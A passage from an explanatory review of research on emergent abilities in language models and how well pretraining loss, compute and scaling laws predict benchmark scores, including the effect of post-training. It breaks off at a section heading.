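They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities other researchers had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match with the target answer and multiple choice, both of which are all-or-nothing. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Those jumps disappeared too. However, the 92 percent only counts where jumps had been reported, and most of those abilities were never rescored this way.

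The independence assumption is false, as the three researchers acknowledged, but the predicted curves still resembled the published ones. The more serious limitation is that partly correct answers are often useless. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with 18 of 20 digits right, so the jump in usefulness is real even if nothing abrupt happened in the model. Forecasters can still extend a smooth per-token curve and then convert it into a whole-answer score.

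### Right answers and their rivals

Long answers cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single letter. Testers typically count the option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Unlike the loss, the mark depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong options.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option of a four-option question. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly, even though the loss is the same.

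The table below uses invented numbers for three models of increasing size. Any remaining probability is on tokens that are not among the options.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two wrong options together | Loss in nats | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.91 | right |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.30 | wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 | right |

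The loss falls at every step, but the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. Most of the drop in loss from the small model to the medium one comes from learning that one of the four options should come next, which does little to help the model pick the correct one.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested how the choice of metric affects the correlation between a model's training compute and its result on each question, using five families of public models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40 percent when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, and it fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. The Brier score did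 not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

They argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because the mark on each question depends on whether any wrong option is more probable than the correct one, and the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to that. This argument is less convincing, because their measurements concern individual questions and a score averaged over a large test can be much steadier. How closely such averages follow the loss is a separate question. They do show that forecasting the loss on a question is not enough to forecast the mark. A better forecast would also have to model the probabilities of the wrong options, which varied by many orders of magnitude for any given probability on the correct one.

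### Many abrupt skills, one smooth total

In both of these explanations, the model itself could be improving gradually. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead proposed that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and the model either has it or lacks it. Larger training runs add more of these skills, starting with the most useful, and how often they are needed to predict text follows a power law.

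A smooth loss curve follows from these assumptions. Number the skills from the most to the least used, and let the share of tokens that depend on skill k be

p(k) = k^−(α + 1) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that the average loss on a skill's tokens is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

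L(n) = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that depend on skills after the nth)

That share shrinks in proportion to n^−α, so the loss approaches a floor, a, along a power law. The loss curve has the same shape as a scaling law, even though the model learned each skill in a single step.

This numerical example uses α = 0.34, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for model size, and follows skill number 500. It assumes that the loss on a token is 4.7 nats if the model lacks the relevant skill and 1.7 nats if it has it.

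| Skills learned | Tokens that depend on a missing skill | Average loss in nats | Loss on tokens that need skill 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 2.82 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 17% | 2.22 | 4.7 |
| 499 | 10.04% | 2.0012 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 10.03% | 2.0010 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1.94 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 1.81 | 1.7 |

Skill 500 matters for about one token in 15,000. When the model learns it, the probability it typically gives the right token there rises from under 1 percent to about 18 percent, and anyone testing that skill sees a sudden improvement. But the average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, about a hundredth of the typical error in a good forecast of the loss. So in this model, even an almost perfect forecast of the loss curve would not reveal when any particular skill would arrive.

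The theory also predicts how the exponents for model size and data are related. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, α is the exponent for model size. If a model needs to see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, rarer skills need more text, and the exponent for data is α/(α + 1). With α at 0.34 that is 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent for model size is 0.348, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is much higher, at 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. An alternative in that paper, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, which agrees better with published results but also fails in some cases. Both models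 assume that skills are discrete.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of 500 small puzzles on which the theory works. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether a particular set of three bits in a string of 100 contains an odd or even number of ones. How often each puzzle appears follows a power law. Small networks trained on the mixture made no progress on a given puzzle for a while and then solved it quickly. Because this happened at a different time for each puzzle, the total loss fell smoothly.

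Results from real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, a public family trained on the Pile, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory in its simplest form requires. For most, it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting such a token draws on many skills at once. That would be consistent with the theory, but the same pattern would appear if many abilities simply improved gradually. Most of the average loss came from the minority of tokens that the models predicted badly, at 5 to 10 bits each. The quantization model shows that a smooth curve can be made entirely of jumps, but it is still unknown how much of the curve for real language models is made of them.

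### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that a model's loss predicts jumps in ability better than its size does. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave every copy 12 tests. When they plotted score against loss, the points for the three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to match a larger model's loss also matched its scores.

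Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily as soon as the loss began to fall. The other four tests were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training, never got far above guessing on the same four tests.

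Difficulty seems to explain the split better than format does. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but performance on it improved from the start. Its answers are in an article included in the prompt, whereas MMLU requires the model to have learned the subject already.

Du and colleagues knew the 2023 argument about metrics, so they rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam with two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that put all its probability on one option at random would average 1.5, so it could halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. This weakens one part of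 the 2023 argument, because a smooth Brier curve shows gradual progress in the ability itself only where the score is already better than that of uniform guessing. Similarly, some of the early improvement in cross-entropy that Wei and colleagues saw could come from learning the format of the answers.

The result led Du and colleagues to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Scaling laws relate loss to model size, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. For example, with unlimited data and Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model would need about twice as many parameters to reach a loss of 2.1 as to reach 2.2.

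This result has three caveats. The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' tokenizer and mixture of text. The curve bent at the threshold and scores then climbed gradually, so "abrupt" somewhat overstates the change. Researchers found the threshold by training models that crossed it. Du and colleagues give no method for finding the next one in advance, and say that there may not be one.

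Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) reached similar results with a different kind of model in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained small models on sequences of points, each sequence generated by its own hidden rule. They cut several sequences into segments, shuffled the segments together and put a label before each one to show which sequence it belonged to. When a label reappeared, the model had to recall that sequence and continue it.

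The models learned to predict the second point after a repeated label well before the first, although the label alone contained enough information to predict both. Predicting the first point means using the label to find the right sequence. To predict the second, a model can instead work out which sequence the first point fits. The error on the first point stayed flat for millions of examples and then dropped sharply. All-or-nothing marking cannot have caused the drop, because the measure was squared error, which gives partial credit.

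Daniels and colleagues compared four model sizes. Larger models made both transitions after fewer examples, but at nearly the same losses. The models began to improve on the second point at a loss slightly above 0.1 and on the first at about 0.065, though the model called "tiny" began to improve on the first at a loss about 0.02 higher. These losses are squared errors and can't be compared with losses in nats. Two parts of one short task thus had different thresholds, and passing one was no sign that the other was close.

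Something similar happened when OLMo-2, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, translated from Spanish to English. When the examples in the prompt were labeled "X:" and "Y:", the model's accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped about 50,000 steps into training, while its accuracy on the second token was higher and improved gradually. With the labels "Spanish:" and "English:", the gap between the two accuracies disappeared. The model could already start a translation before the jump, but it could not infer from the examples that it was supposed to translate. A forecaster who tested only the "X:" and "Y:" prompt would have dated the ability to translate much too late.

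### Jumps that remain under any metric

Changing the metric removes a jump if partial success was already increasing, as it was in GPT-3's arithmetic, but not if the model has to find a particular method before it can make any progress. The best recent evidence for this second kind of jump comes from training the same model many times.

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, from one random set of starting parameters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size on addition, changing only the random seed, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, some models learned a method that works for longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly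 from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have reported a sudden breakthrough.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether all-or-nothing marking had created the two groups. They replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model improves, and the groups remained.

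Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a public model with half a billion parameters, and reset the final layers of each to random values. They then trained each copy further on news articles mixed with exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, nearly all the copies scored close to zero on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU because they did not produce a valid option. With 10 percent, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 were around that level or above it. The loss on the exam answers also split into two groups at 10 percent, but the distribution of the ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

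That last result casts doubt on the idea that loss determines ability. If two models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ in whether they can take an exam at all, a loss threshold can at best indicate how likely a model is to have an ability. Du and colleagues trained only one model of each size to the end, so they would not have noticed such differences. The two findings are compatible if the chance of success rises from near zero to near one over a narrow range of loss, but nobody has shown this for large models. Resetting a small model's last layers is also an artificial way to imitate a new training run.

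Zhao and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the figure that 8 percent of BIG-Bench's sharpest jumps remain emergent. This appears to be the remainder after the paper's 92 percent. If so, it is the share of jumps reported under other metrics, not the share shown to remain under a continuous metric, for which no good estimate exists. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concluded that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. Berti and colleagues would prefer to settle each case by looking for a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability. Nobody has done this for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

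Researchers have found abrupt changes in a few simple abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, a model was given a list of digits followed by the start of the same list, and had to predict the next digit. All ten models learned this at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability that a model gave to the correct digit stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

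The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token influences a prediction. The weights had been spread almost evenly over the text, and they became concentrated on the few tokens that mattered. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns for 16 of the model's attention units into the version saved just before the jump, and most of the ability appeared there too. So for these tasks, the earlier version had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The researchers found the same result on three other tasks, including working out which person in a sentence receives something. The tasks are all simple, the models are small by current standards, and the main tests used one prompt per task. The results are weak evidence about abilities such as writing software, which draw on many skills and may therefore improve more gradually.

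Jumps like these could still be predictable from something other than the loss. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked copying in five sets of Pythia models. In each set, copying was almost absent at one saved stage of training and nearly complete at the next. A related but simpler attention pattern, in which the model attends to the previous token, had already grown to about ten times its starting level by then. In four of the five sets, an alarm based on this pattern went off one to eight stages before the best possible alarm based on a loss threshold. The loss alarm still did better than the researchers had expected, giving about one stage of real warning. In one of the smallest models, the copying mechanism weakened substantially long after it had formed.

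This approach requires knowing which internal change to watch for, which is easier for copying because it is among the best understood abilities of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that an ability can appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually, so testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one.

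## How well loss predicts scores on tests

Du and colleagues found that models of three sizes with the same loss had the same scores. This is one case of a broader claim that pretrained models with equal loss have equal abilities, regardless of size or training time. Lourie and colleagues named this the perplexity-capability correspondence in their 2026 study of small models. (Models with equal loss also have equal perplexity.) If the correspondence holds, a bigger model or a better architecture improves abilities only by lowering the loss.

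If loss and test score correspond, a single curve links them and every model lies on it. People easily confuse this with the stronger claim that the scores of existing models are enough to predict the score of a future model with a lower loss than any so far. That prediction also requires knowing the shape of the curve at lower losses, where there is no data.

### What has to stay the same

The correspondence can only hold between models that are alike in certain ways. Lourie and colleagues emphasise the pretraining data, and the other conditions follow from how researchers measure loss and scores:

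- The models trained on the same mixture of text, though one may have read more of it than the other.
- Their losses come from the same validation corpus, in bits per byte or per character if their tokenizers differ.
- They see a similar amount of context when predicting. A longer window lowers the loss but does little for a test with short questions.
- They take the same test, with the same prompt, the same number of answer options and the same marking.
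- Neither has had post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that usually follow pretraining.

Model size, length of training, hyperparameters, architecture and tokenizer can all differ.

Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on one collection of educational web text, choosing the number of layers and other details of the architecture at random for some of them. On each of six multiple-choice tests, models with similar losses had similar scores, whatever their size or design. The curves relating score to loss differed greatly between tests, and on some tests scores did not rise steadily as loss fell.

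The points scatter around each curve, so the claim is that models with equal loss have the same chance of any given score. This allows for the differences that Zhao and colleagues saw between copies of one model with nearly the same training loss. The plotted models were also very small, so they probably did little better than guessing on a hard exam such as MMLU. Similar scores among models that are all guessing are weak evidence that loss predicts scores.

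### Turning a loss into a score

The best-known method for converting loss into a score comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of web text and other documents, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from C4 and its average error, the share of questions it got wrong, across 17 tests. The average error fell along an exponential curve:

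error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε is the error of a very bad model, which is below 100 percent because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. The constants k and γ set how quickly the error falls as the loss falls. The formula is a more flexible version of the one for exact answers in the previous section. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, it gives the chance of getting at least one token wrong.

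For models trained on RedPajama, the fit gave ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. Gadre and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for the loss:

loss = 1.84 + (212 × M^0.136 + 367 × M^(−0.136)) ÷ C^0.136

M is the number of training tokens per parameter and C is the number of operations in training. Their largest model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, so M is 20 and the bracket comes to about 563. C is about 5.7 × 10²¹, and C to the power 0.136 is about 910. The predicted loss is therefore 1.84 + 563/910, or 2.46 nats. For that loss, the error formula gives an average error of 0.857 − 0.381, or about 48 percent.

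The same two formulas give the other rows of this table, all at 20 tokens per parameter. The last two rows go beyond any model in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss on C4, in nats | Predicted average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 million | 3.1 billion | 3.58 | 69% |
| 411 million | 8.2 billion | 3.17 | 63% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 2.80 | 56% |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 2.46 | 48% |
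| 22 billion | 436 billion | 2.29 | 43% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.84 | 26% |

The last row depends entirely on the fitted floor. If the true floor were 0.15 nats lower, the final error would be 20 percent instead of 26. (At losses below about 1.3 nats, the formula gives a negative error, which is impossible, but the fitted floor keeps models well above that.)

Gadre and colleagues fitted the error curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took more than 20 times the compute. The measured error was within 0.05 percent of the prediction. Some of that precision was luck. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, the prediction was off by 10.6 percent. They concluded that forecasting scores requires larger trial runs than forecasting loss.

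Forecasts for single tests were much less accurate. The table shows the gap between predicted and measured error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the measured error.

| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBook QA (elementary science facts) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
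| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a scene) | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average over 17 tests | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The average is presumably so much easier to predict because overestimates and underestimates on individual tests cancel out. The choice of tests could also have helped, since the 17 were those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 points. That rule excludes any ability that appears only in larger models. When Gadre and colleagues repeated the exercise with all 46 of their tests, the prediction was still off by less than 3 percent, but a test on which every model guesses is easy to predict because it adds a nearly constant error to the average. An average like this is useful for ranking models but much less useful for finding out whether a future model will be able to do a particular task.

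### Each training mixture has its own curve

The training data has to stay the same because the formula's fitted constants depend on it. At a loss of 2.5 nats on C4, the formula gives an average error of about 49 percent for models trained on RedPajama or RefinedWeb, but 54 percent for models trained on C4 itself. Training on C4 makes a model better at predicting C4, partly through familiarity with the source that doesn't help on the tests.

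Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked at this more systematically, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They changed one ingredient of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Each curve linked the loss on ordinary text to the loss on a test, which they defined as the loss on the correct answer given the question. The same formula fitted nearly all of the curves:

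test loss − test floor = K × (text loss − text floor)^κ

The excess loss on the test is K times the κ-th power of the excess loss on ordinary text, with K and κ fitted separately for each kind of model.

Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved it slightly. Changing the architecture hardly mattered, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which does not use attention. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. Changing the tokenizer usually had a small effect when the researchers measured loss in bits per byte, but one group of public models was clearly off the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect a difference in how those models were built, but did not test this.

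This work only partly supports the claim that loss corresponds to capability, though Lourie and colleagues cite it as showing that. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not the share of questions answered correctly. As the previous section explained, whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. The Mamba models in the study never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet their loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as on other tests.

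An earlier, often-cited result seems to contradict the finding about data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models from many organisations, trained on different data. It plotted each model's average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics against its bits per character on recent text, and all the models lay close to one straight line. The correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points.

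This is partly because Huang and colleagues measured loss on text that matched the subject of each test: web pages for the knowledge tests, Python code from GitHub for the coding tests and mathematics papers for the mathematics tests. The relationship between loss and scores was much weaker when they used web pages for mathematics or code for general knowledge. Their measure of loss therefore already reflected part of the effect of training data, because a model trained on a lot of mathematics has a lower loss on mathematics papers.

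Second, a 3-point scatter can hide much of the effect of training data, which was about 5 points in Gadre and colleagues' example. An exponential curve also looks almost straight over a short range of losses. Third, Huang and colleagues excluded three models in Alibaba's Qwen series from the mathematics fit because there were signs that they had been trained on the benchmarks' training questions and, for one benchmark, the test questions too. All three scored above the line. Excluding them was reasonable, but they are examples of how training data can raise a score without a matching change in loss. DeepSeek's coding models were also consistently above the line on two coding tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on private data resembling the tests, but could not check.

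Choosing a different validation corpus can reverse a comparison between training mixtures. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed the models from Gadre and colleagues and plotted the same scores against loss on C4 and against loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Test | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
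| HellaSwag | Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama lie on the same curve | Models trained on C4 look much better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation) | Models trained on RedPajama look better | Models trained on C4 look better |

Both columns use the same models and scores. The reversal probably occurs because C4 contains very little code, while RedPajama contains a fair amount. A model trained on RedPajama can reach a given loss on code while it is still quite weak, but a model trained on C4 has to be much stronger in general to reach the same loss, so it has higher scores. Neither corpus is the correct one to use, so loss alone is not enough to determine which training mixture is better for a test.

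### Forty-six tests, one at a time

Lourie, Hu and Cho also examined each of the 46 tests from Gadre and colleagues to see how often the relationship between loss and score was regular enough to extrapolate. They counted a test as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential one above. Only 18 tests, or 39 percent, qualified. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour.

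The last two columns of this table apply the distinction between the correspondence and a forecast to each kind.

| Behaviour | What happens to the score as the loss falls | Could equal loss still mean equal scores? | Could small models reveal a larger model's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a smooth curve | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse | It gets worse | Yes | Yes, while the trend lasts |
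| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction | Yes | Only up to the turn |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs steeply | Yes | Not from the flat part |
| Noisy | It improves, with a lot of scatter | Only roughly | Only roughly |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern | Nothing to judge by | No |

The 39 percent result is poor for forecasting but much less damaging to the claim that loss and score are closely linked. Inverse, nonmonotonic and breakthrough behaviour can all occur when every model lies exactly on one curve relating loss to score, because the curve can have any shape. Only noise is direct evidence against such a link.

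Some of that noise probably comes from the tests. Two of the 46 have only 32 questions each. A model that knows half the answers to such a test will typically score about 9 points too high or too low by chance, which can hide a real trend. Other tests may show a trend only once models are good enough to make progress on them. Gadre and colleagues' largest models had only 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, and all of their models scored close to guessing on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems.

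Lourie, Hu and Cho found more evidence that the study design matters when they compared these results with a second project, DataDecide, which had tested models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Ten tests appeared in both. For three of those ten, the researchers show plots in which the behaviour differed:

- Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell in the first set of models but followed a clean curve in the second. Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer options.
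- Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set. Those models covered too narrow a range of losses, and the trend appeared over the wider range in the first set.
- Scores on MMLU improved in both, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.

The share of predictable tests therefore depends on how researchers run the tests, and the 39 percent figure is specific to one set of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods might make scores more predictable, and recommend checking that a curve exists for a particular test and setup before extending it.

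### Predicting scores without the loss

A forecaster can also skip the loss and fit a curve directly from training compute to the score. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. It fitted a power law to models trained with a thousandth of the compute, then forecast how often GPT-4's programs would pass the checks in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The forecast was for an average on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem can get worse as models grow, even when the average improves smoothly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the source of this account, makes the strongest case for the direct method.

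They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments. The training mixture was 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they found that accuracy followed a formula with two constants:

−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α vary by test. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

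Suppose a model's rescaled accuracy is 30 percent and ten times the compute raises it to 45 percent. The negative logarithm of the accuracy falls from 1.20 to 0.80, or by a factor of 0.66. Another tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.66 again, to 0.53, which corresponds to an accuracy of 59 percent. The curve can fit tests on which progress starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows down as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

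Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted accuracy for larger ones, with up to 6.7 times the compute. These are the average misses on eight of the twelve tests and overall:

| Test | Miss in percentage points | Miss as a share of the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.7 | 1.3% |
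| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP (harder programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| Average over all 12 | 2.0 | 4.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts are much better than Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for single tests, though the percentages aren't directly comparable. Gadre and colleagues divided each miss by the error rate, while Krajewski and colleagues divided it by the accuracy. On HellaSwag, where accuracy was about 80 percent, a miss of 3 points is about 15 percent of the error rate, compared with 26 to 82 percent in Gadre and colleagues' study.

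The gap with Lourie, Hu and Cho's 39 percent has several causes. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular tests on which models of this size make progress, and fitted the curve only to runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points, so a test on which scores had not yet begun to rise would have contributed no data. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tests. Their forecasts also covered only a small drop in loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 6.7 times the compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The two studies are compatible if scores are often unpredictable until a while after a model starts to do better than guessing, and usually predictable after that.

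The direct method also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight tests well, but the models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics. In the formula, accuracy eventually reaches 100 percent, which is impossible on tests with wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower maximum for those tests.

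### Good correlation, poor forecast

Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct method with forecasts that go through the loss, first predicting the loss from compute and then the accuracy from the loss. They tried two curves for the step from loss to accuracy, a straight line and an S-shaped curve. The forecasts through the loss missed by 6.7 and 6.4 percent on average, against 2.0 percent for the direct formula. (That 2.0 percent does not match the 4.7 percent average in their main results for the same formula, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.)

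The forecasts failed even though loss and accuracy were closely linked. Among the models Krajewski and colleagues had trained, every version of the loss they tried explained more than 95 percent of the variation in accuracy. They attribute the failure to small errors in the forecast loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into accuracy. A curve that fits well over the losses already reached can also have the wrong shape just beyond them.

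Du and colleagues found a clearer example on MMLU, where scores began to rise only once loss fell below about 2.2. A researcher whose best model had a loss of 2.3 could have fully confirmed the correspondence between loss and scores and still had no way of knowing that scores were about to rise.

For some purposes, the relationship between loss and test scores is useful even without forecasting scores. Lourie and colleagues used it to compare two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. After checking that both designs lay on the same curve of score against loss, they compared only how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The design that needs less compute to reach a lower loss also needs less compute to gain the abilities that come with it, so the researchers did not need to know what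 those abilities would be.

The main advantage of predicting accuracy from loss, rather than directly from compute, is that the relationship should still hold when the architecture or hyperparameters improve. A curve from compute to accuracy describes one training recipe, and either improvement would make it out of date. The curve from loss to accuracy does not hold when the training data changes, however, and developers often change their data between generations of models, for example by adding more code or mathematics or by filtering out low-quality pages. A forecast of abilities several years ahead that relies on loss therefore assumes either that the training mixture will stay roughly the same or that the effect of changing it is known in advance.

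## Whether the link survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The correspondence between loss and test scores holds for models straight out of pretraining, which few people use. Such a model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and may answer a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict examples of good answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as before on a much smaller and narrower set of texts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, groups these methods under post-training and traces the term's first prominent public use to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023.

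The link could break in two ways, and there is evidence for both. A base model with a lower loss might be a worse starting point for post-training, or post-training might add abilities that the pretraining loss does not reflect.

### Better base, worse finished model

Weight decay, usually set to 0.1, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning.

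The clearest reversal came from OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, seven times the ratio used for Chinchilla. Pretraining loss was 2.6088 with weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the model with the lowest loss did noticeably worse than the other two, and the one with weight decay of 0.3 did best. The lowest and highest losses differ by almost 0.1 nats. By Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a model half a nat above its irreducible loss would need about four times the compute to lower its loss that much.

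The table shows which weight decay worked best by each standard, among the values tried.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best reasoning scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

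Models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, although each row is based on ten models or fewer. The two standards agreed for the largest model. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large models, or ones trained for very long, a much lower loss may matter more than the benefits of extra weight decay.

They attribute those benefits to plasticity, a trained model's ability to adapt to further training on something new. With more weight decay, a simple classifier could predict the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal activations, so fine-tuning may have had less to rebuild. The models also fitted their training text less closely, with a smaller gap between their loss on that text and on unseen text. The matrices that control attention became simpler, which may have kept the models from learning quirks of the pretraining data. These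 explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not show that any of them caused the better scores.

### Pretraining for too long

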